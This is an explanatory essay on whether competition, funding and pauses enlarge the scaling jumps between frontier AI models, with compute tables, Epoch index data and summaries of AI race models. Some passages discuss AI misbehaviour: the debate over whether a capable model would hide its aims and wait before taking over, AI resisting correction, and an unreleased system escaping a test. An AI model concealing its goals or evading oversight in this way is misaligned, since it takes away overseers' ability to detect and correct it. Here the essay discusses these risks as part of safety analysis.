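# Do competition, funding and unused compute push AI developers toward larger scaling jumps?

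## What is a scaling jump, and why would its size matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers improve their models mainly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computation, more data and better methods than the last. They may reach the same capability on the same date whether they scale in many small steps or a few large ones, but smaller steps produce more models along the way for anyone to examine. A scaling jump is the distance from one examined model to the next. People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about what makes these jumps larger, particularly whether competition between companies, the timing of funding and data centres, or a halt to development would.

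### Compute, algorithms and post-training

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

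More training compute lowers a model's error in a fairly regular way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which error followed a smooth power law as scale grew by six orders of magnitude. The paper names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the inputs behind most long-run progress.

Better methods raise capability without extra chips. A new network design or cleaner training text lets a developer reach the same level with fewer calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers also use post-training, which is further training on worked examples, human ratings and checkable tasks, to turn a text predictor into an assistant.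 Many forms of it add capability using fairly little compute.

Effective compute folds these gains into one number. It is training compute adjusted for better algorithms: the compute an older method would need to reach the same performance. As a formula,

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a developer uses four times as much compute as it did for its last model, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same calculation in a footnote, where 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms make a 9x "effective scaleup".

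The number is rough, partly because an efficiency gain can depend on the scale at which it is measured. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Estimates of the yearly gain from better software vary widely. The essay's best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025 when post-training is included, compared with an older figure of about 3x for pre-training alone. The higher range describes how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which may differ from how fast the most advanced models improve.

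### The jump, and three ways to skip a scale

A scaling jump, or step, is the ratio of a model's effective compute to that of the most capable earlier model that researchers have trained and studied. An intermediate scale is one between two successive models, where the developer could have trained and studied another model. In the example above, the jump is 12x. If the developer had first trained and studied a model at 4x, it would have reached the same scale in two jumps, of 4x and then 3x.

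A developer can skip an intermediate scale by never training a model there, or by training one and moving on without studying its safety. Until someone tests that model, it gives no more warning than if it had never been trained, so the jump is just as large.

In the remaining case, the developer trains and studies a model but never releases it. The jump is still small by the definition above, but fewer people can notice problems with the model. Shah and colleagues expect the combined efforts of a model's users to reveal capabilities that the company overlooked.

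A long training run also passes through intermediate scales, so a developer can test a half-trained model. Anthropic planned to do this in the first version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), but noted that a half-trained model has not yet gone through some of its fine-tuning and that its performance may not rise in line with compute in the middle of a run. Testing such a checkpoint is better than not testing at all, but it is a poor substitute for testing a finished model at that scale.

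### Step size and the interval between models

Step size and speed are different quantities, and a simple identity connects them:

step multiple = G^t

Here G is the factor by which inputs grow each year, and t is the number of years between one model and the next. The formula is ordinary compounding. It assumes that growth is steady and that each model uses all the inputs available at the time.

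According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, a gap of three months between models gives a step of about 1.5x, a gap of one year gives 5x, and a gap of 33 months, roughly that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, gives about 84x. The first row of the table shows these figures. The other rows multiply the compute trend by two of the software estimates above to show how much the step sizes change when better methods are also counted.

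| Yearly growth of inputs (G) | 3 months | 1 year | 33 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (training compute alone) | 1.5x | 5x | 84x |
| 15x (with 3x a year from software) | 2.0x | 15x | about 1,700x |
| 50x (with 10x a year from software) | 2.7x | 50x | about 47,000x |

The uncertainty about software hardly matters for short gaps but outweighs everything else for long ones, so the values in the bottom right-hand corner are unreliable.

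Two developers whose inputs both grow 5x a year progress at the same speed. But if one trains a model every quarter and the other trains one a year, the first takes four steps of about 1.5x each year, while the second takes one step of 5x. To keep every step below 4x, a developer whose inputs grow 5x a year must train and study a new model about every ten months. If its inputs grow 50x a year, it must do so about every four months.

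Anything that lengthens the interval while inputs keep growing therefore enlarges the step. A late data centre, a slow funding round or a legal ban could do this. A pause is a period in which developers stop training more capable models, by choice or by rule, while other activity may continue. If chip purchases and research continue during the pause, the inputs for a larger step accumulate. If they stop too, G falls to 1 and waiting does not enlarge the step. An overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly raise capability if they wanted to and were allowed to.

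G^t is the size of the step that a developer could take after waiting t years. The developer could still cover the same increase in smaller steps, training and studying a model or two along the way. Whether it would do so depends on its incentives, which the formula doesn't capture.

### The case for small steps

Safety researchers use existing models to develop their methods, such as training techniques for keeping a model honest and monitoring systems for catching misbehavior. When a new model arrives, they must rely on those methods before they have much experience with it. The more similar the new model is to the old one, the more likely those methods are to still work. Smaller jumps also mean that developers build more models before reaching any given capability, which gives researchers more chances to see a method fail while the damage is still modest.

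Because developers train models in discrete sizes, a developer can overshoot a danger threshold it meant to stop short of. To guard against this, Anthropic promised in 2023 to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, and it aimed for the tests to trigger about 6x before the level that worried it. A model that only just failed to trigger the tests would have four times the effective compute by the next round, which is still within the sixfold margin. An 84x increase between tests would far exceed that margin. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2023 commitment to run evaluations at every doubling of effective compute.

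Anthropic dropped its fixed 6x buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable than those already covered. The size of the step between reports therefore depends on how fast inputs grow. Over six months, the step is about 2.2x if inputs grow 5x a year, and about 7x if they grow 50x a year.

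Google DeepMind gives the fullest account of why a developer might count on small steps. Shah and colleagues base the company's safety work partly on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If so, a developer can test its safety methods as it goes, and can prepare for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might plausibly bring rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. The assumption allows for some surprises, provided that they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

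Their evidence is reasonably good for broad measures. One study they cite used models with a twentieth of the compute to predict average performance across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Another found errors of up to 20 points on broad benchmarks when it extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a task. The two they describe, GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, both involved increases in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

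Even if approximate continuity holds, performance can rise a long way between two widely spaced points on a smooth curve. Shah and colleagues observe that very large jumps in performance look rare "particularly when measurements are taken at relatively close increments" of compute. A developer that skips several intermediate scales can therefore be badly surprised even if the assumption is correct.

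Shah and colleagues also caution that the assumption doesn't limit how fast capability grows over calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, inputs could grow so quickly that capability leaps within months while staying on trend relative to inputs. In the identity, G rises, so a short t no longer guarantees a small step. They conclude that AI would then have to do much of the safety planning and monitoring too, because people could not keep up.

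### The case against relying on them

Even a small scaling step can cross a dangerous threshold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, centers on the point where an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and argues that after that point it must never want to do either. However many tests developers run before the threshold, the models they test lack those abilities. The book's online supplement compares this to judging whether a colleague would be a safe dictator of a country by letting him play dictator of a town, where the residents can still throw him out. However small the steps, one of them will cross the threshold, and Yudkowsky holds that safety methods developed before it must still work after it, even if progress is continuous.

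The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes that researchers will have to generalise from a harmless chatbot to a system that could seize power. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion beneath it, he describes a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with somewhat more responsibility. On his account, researchers only have to generalise from the problems they have already faced to the next one. If models were acquiring a tendency to act covertly, he expects that it would show up in failures of growing size well before any model could do irreparable harm. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another reply to the book, extends the argument to AI systems that train their own successors. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one, which means making sure it can still be trusted.

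*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a distinction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that resolves part of this disagreement. He separates the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try from the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. The first can be true even if the second is false. Small steps still leave developers with a critical try, but can improve their odds of succeeding at it.

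How much small steps improve the odds depends on whether a dangerous model would give itself away early. Barak finds it implausible that a generation of models that still bungles other tasks would hide its aims perfectly so that a later one could take over. His critics in the thread answer that revolting too soon is obviously a bad plan, so a model capable enough to worry about would wait. If they are right, a long series of small steps could produce clean test results and still end in disaster. Evidence from present systems does not settle this, because both sides expect today's models to make clumsy, visible mistakes.

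Barak grants a more ordinary worry, that developers may see the failures, explain them away, and carry on to the next model. In that case, he writes, they would have had "many shots and missed them all".

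## How large have the jumps between frontier models been?

The largest known jumps in training compute between flagship models came early. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 with 68 times as much as GPT-3. Later jumps have been smaller where estimates exist, and one model used less compute than its predecessor. Training compute became a poorer guide to capability after 2024, so test scores matter more for recent models.

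### Training compute

Most developers of closed models keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. When Epoch AI knows which chips a developer used and for how long, it can calculate the total. Otherwise, it often works backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table uses Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for every model except GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is based on the statement in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's training a million times. The last column shows the step given by the identity G^t if compute grows 5x a year.

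| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Months | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 10^21 to 3.1 × 10^23 | about 300x | 15 | 7.5x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3.1 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 68x | 33 | 84x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 | 18x | 23 | 22x |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 3.8 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^25 | 0.17x | 5 | 2.0x |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 3.0 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 | 12x | 6 | 2.2x |
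| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 3.5 × 10^26 to 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4x | 5 | 2.0x |

The identity fits the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for yearly growth, which compounds to between 45x and 138x over 33 months, and the actual jump was 68x. Both models were among the largest of their time and so helped set the trend, which makes this weaker confirmation.

It does badly where a developer had not been using all the inputs it could get. OpenAI could multiply its compute 300-fold in 15 months because it had spent so little on GPT-2. xAI, the company behind Grok, was catching up with larger rivals when it raised its compute 12-fold in six months. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month and used about the same amount of compute.

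The estimates vary considerably. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it a 3x step from GPT-4 instead of 18x. The higher figure fits better with the team's stated aim. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump".

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in where compute helps most. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the stage in which they learn to predict text, as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to benefit from much more post-training. They used reinforcement learning,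 in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now achieves the performance that previously took $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

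OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model needs many slow, expensive experiments, as well as training problems that take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a "GPT-5" since late 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5.

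GPT-5 was a step up in effective compute. If it beat GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute, its methods must have been more than six times as efficient, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more. Compute used for reinforcement learning improved the model far more than the same amount used for pre-training, so the raw total doesn't reflect most of the gain. Epoch AI also asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

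Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, after which further gains would again require more total compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction, because no reliable public estimate exists for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to June, has figures for some models with published weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but none for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. The estimate is based on the number of chips that a leading company could plausibly have run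 for three months, so it is closer to a guess at how much compute Anthropic could have used than to a measurement.

### Gains in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability on a common scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

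The table lists models that set a record on Epoch AI's index, but omits o3-pro and some early 2024 leaders. The last row comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, and other models may have held the record between April and September.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 4.2 |
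| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.0 |
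| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 6 |

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The 17 changes raised the record by 35.5 points in total, or about two points each. The two biggest gains before Astra came from the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when such models were in development. This faster progress has mostly come as frequent small gains.

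Many of these gains are smaller than the measurement error. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, runs from 155 to 165. The index covers only models released since 2023, so it can't be used to measure how much capability improved in the 68-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Among models with both measures, larger increases in compute have not consistently come with larger gains in score. Grok 3 scored 8.3 points higher than Grok 2 with 12 times the compute, and Grok 4 gained another 8.0 points with only 1.4 times the compute of Grok 3. GPT-4.5, despite its size, scored 137.6, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

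Differences in inference compute, the compute used to answer questions, also make jumps between models harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the Pro version, which uses more compute for each answer, scores 2.7 points higher. That gap is larger than the average increase when the lead changes, and it may not have required a new training run.

### Whose step, and who sees it

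A developer can improve greatly on its own previous model while advancing the industry's frontier little or not at all. xAI gained eight points with Grok 4, but this only matched the score that o3 had reached three months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.3 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025 but raised the industry record by only 2.9. GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 but only about 1.1 times as much as Grok 3, which xAI had released ten days earlier.

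Both ratios matter for safety. Outside researchers can test any public model, so the industry step is a fair guide to how unfamiliar a new system will be to them. A developer's own safety team can also test a rival's public model, but it can't inspect the rival's training or, if the weights are secret, try its own safety training on them. For that work, the relevant step is the larger one within the company.

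The public may also see smaller steps than the developer takes. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies and withheld it from everyone else on safety grounds. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that this model was less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.8, released in May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). In June Anthropic released a still more capable model in two versions. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version for trusted partners.

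Users therefore saw gradual gains on the public index of 0.8 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, 2.0 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and 2.7 points from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Inside Anthropic, however, the frontier had moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in one step.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview an unusually large step?

Capabilities have recently improved faster on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This version includes many unpublished benchmarks, so its scores don't match the public ones. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The later line is between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which recent model is chosen as the point where the slope changes.

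*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, converts this into time. Based on Anthropic's graph, it puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a gain of eight points in two months. A comment on the essay quotes a later calculation by Anthropic, in which the old trend rises 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. The two roughly agree, since two months on the old trend would add 2.3 points, for a total gain of 8.1. At the old rate, that is about seven months of progress. The figure in the title is somewhat higher because it comes from the steepest of Anthropic's fitted lines.

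Anthropic warns that the error bars are large, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well and a different selection could change its score. The public index gives some reason to doubt that the step was exceptional. It has no score for Mythos Preview, but the model's successor, Fable 5, scores about 5.5 points higher than Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview would have scored no higher than Fable 5, its step was no larger than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which was 5.9 points in ten weeks. This is only suggestive, because Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered some of its results.

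In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, which jump between models was larger depended on the task. On a task to speed up code that trains a language model, Opus 4.5 achieved a 17x speedup, Opus 4.6 34x and Mythos Preview 52x, so the first jump was proportionally larger. On a task that involved training a four-legged robot, the two Opus models scored 19.5 and 21.0 and Mythos Preview scored 30.9, so the jump to Mythos Preview was larger.

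The clearest evidence of a large step is in hacking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding weaknesses. Companies that used it reported finding many more, but they also had up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic to spend on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, received one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it.

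Mythos Preview's larger size may explain much of its jump above the trend. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the jump to size and notes that Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old trend line. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes a similar view, citing leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus. Anthropic credits human research and says it cannot publish the details. If the size explanation is right, Mythos Preview was a one-off scaling jump, and progress among models of the same size should return to roughly the old pace.

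### Small training runs

Developers usually try out a large training run on smaller models first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known account. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models with the same methods, measured the error of each, and fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the error, C is training compute, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. OpenAI used a similar method to predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a coding test, from models with no more than a thousandth of its compute.

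These runs did little to shorten the jump from GPT-3. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI described as a first "test run" of its new training system, fell between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI released it to the public in 2022, so the jump to GPT-4 from the most capable model people had already studied was smaller than 68x.

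Developers now train far more models than they release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. Some of those experiments may well have been at intermediate scales. But to predict a larger model's error, a developer only has to measure the smaller model's error, which reveals little about whether the smaller model would deceive a user or help with an attack. Even predictions of ability sometimes fail. On Hindsight Neglect, the test mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. To learn about safety from an intermediate model, a developer would have to post-train it and then test its behavior.

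## Does racing lead to larger jumps, or to smaller and more frequent ones?

Competition puts developers under time pressure, which can lead to either larger or smaller jumps. Training and studying an intermediate model delays the next one, which favors larger jumps, but going longer without a release gives customers a reason to switch to a rival, which favors smaller and more frequent ones. Releases since 2024 fit the second effect better, although large jumps have still occurred at a company that was catching up and in a model that its developer kept from the public.

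### The pull in each direction

Racing could lead to larger jumps if the first company to reach some level of capability wins most of the market. Sales along the way would then matter little, and a company should take the fastest route. Post-training and testing an intermediate model uses researchers, chips and months that could go to the final one.

A company that has fallen behind has a further reason to skip intermediate scales. Customers have little use for a model at a scale that rivals passed a year ago, so it makes sense to go straight to the frontier. The company may also gamble on an untested method at full scale, because it has little to lose and could take the lead if the method works. Any developer may also try to advance in secret, so that rivals learn of its progress too late to respond.

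The need for revenue, however, pushes developers toward smaller, more frequent jumps, because customers pay for the models they can use now and many can switch to a better one within days. Large training runs can also disappoint, and the bigger the run, the more money and time the developer loses. GPT-4.5, for example, scored below the older o1 despite its size, and a company with nothing else to sell would have been in trouble.

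A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a developer's internal models improve steadily, and that it loses *a* dollars of monthly revenue for every month by which its released model lags behind them. Over an interval of *t* months between releases it loses at²/2, or at/2 per month on average. Let *F* be the cost of finishing and studying each model, including the cost of delaying the next one. The total cost per month is then

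F/t + at/2,

which is lowest when t = √(2F/a). Shops use the same formula to decide how often to restock.

If *a* is $50 million and *F* is $400 million (both invented figures), the best interval is four months. If competition makes customers four times as quick to leave, *a* quadruples and the interval falls to two months. If competition makes delay so costly that *F* quadruples, the interval rises to eight months. If both quadruple, the interval stays at four months. The effect of competition on the interval therefore depends on which cost it raises by the larger factor.

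Racing may also increase *G*, the factor by which inputs grow each year, because rivals spend more to keep up. A higher *G* makes each step larger if the interval stays the same. If *G* rises from 5x to 10x while the interval falls from 12 months to 8, the step shrinks only slightly, from 5x to 4.6x.

### What the race models cover

Economists and philosophers have modeled AI races, but the best-known model and two recent ones leave out the choice between many small steps and a few large ones.

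*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyzes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Letting teams know how skilled their rivals are can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut safety. Each team makes only one decision about safety, and the race has no intermediate models to skip, so the paper doesn't show whether racing leads to larger jumps.

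Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change course at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit is

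exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β and both are positive.

Whether the firms race depends on how the risk compares with the profit growth they would give up by slowing to the pace of safety. If both slow down, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival continues to take its business. These two quantities divide the outcomes:

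- If the risk is below the lower value, the firms race, and an agreement to pace themselves cannot last.
- If the risk is between the two, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the risk is above the higher value, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In an example from the middle range, a leader with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to race regardless, slowing down yields 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing yields 0.3448. This 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

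Capability in this model rises continuously, up to a maximum speed. In the identity G^t, the firms choose something like *G*, and there is no *t* because the model has no separate AI models. Risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a laggard can rush to the frontier without adding any danger. That assumption is reasonable for a safety researcher who can learn what is needed from the leader's models, but not for the laggard's own safety team, which faces a system far more capable than any it has built.

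Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from a first stage, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to a second, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that reaches the second stage earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

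The labs race for two reasons. Each one bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving first. Gan expresses this as the reduction in cumulative risk that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

- for a racing lab, Nr + κ(N − 1)π
- for all labs under a common rule, r

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the odds of winning depend on the arrival date, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% required under the common rule.

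| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets κ so that racing labs choose to spend 50%. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but gives no evidence that it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

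Gan's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much a lab loses by studying an intermediate model. Suppose the study delays a lab's arrival by three months. If the lab delays alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 29%, and its expected payoff falls by about 8% before counting any gain in safety. If all three labs delay together, their odds stay the same and each loses less than 1% of its expected payoff. A lab could therefore reasonably skip a study that it would carry out if its rivals did the same.

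That calculation leaves out the main reason for frequent releases, because revenue from customers during the race does not enter the labs' payoffs. The model also gives small steps no safety advantage. Its formula for the risk at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where *F* is capability and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The second, which Gan calls step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

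Despite its name, step hazard accrues per unit of capability gained, so with equal safety knowledge a developer faces the same total hazard whether it gains that capability in one step or ten. The argument for small steps requires danger to grow faster than step size. If danger grew with the square of step size, one step of four units would carry 16 units of danger, while four steps of one unit would carry four in total. In Gan's calibration, safety knowledge grows with time and with compute spent on safety research, but having an intermediate model to study does not increase it.

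### Secrecy and the lag before release

A developer knows what its unreleased models can do before its rivals find out. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace itself can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 1/2) and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of work at top speed. The rival can start racing once it notices, but it cannot close the gap.

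A longer lag makes this more tempting. If the risk can never grow large enough to make it worthwhile for a firm to slow down alone, pacing survives in the middle range of risk only when the lag is shorter than some limit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organization METR, track and report their internal progress. Gan likewise notes that a secret advance would improve a lab's odds even under a common rule.

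This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because each team in the older model decides only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety it gives up. In the newer model, a firm can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI companies release systems repeatedly and watch one another closely, so the newer model fits them better.

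Actual lags before public access have varied. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. After Claude Mythos Preview, the public waited about two months for a model at least as capable.

A lag before release can make several internal steps look like one to rivals and outside researchers. It can also lead to harm, because an unreleased AI system could do damage inside the company or escape from a test. The extended model leaves out this harm, since only released systems create risk in it. It also leaves out a firm's option to hold a system back for longer, which is how a developer would prepare a surprise.

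### An experiment on falling behind

The idea that developers who are behind take bigger risks is easier to test on people than on companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

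The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, while a single round paid at most 2.4. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference, with a figure caption reporting more Unsafe play at higher risk and the regression estimates pointing to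 less.

The claim in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern is that players imitated their opponents. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

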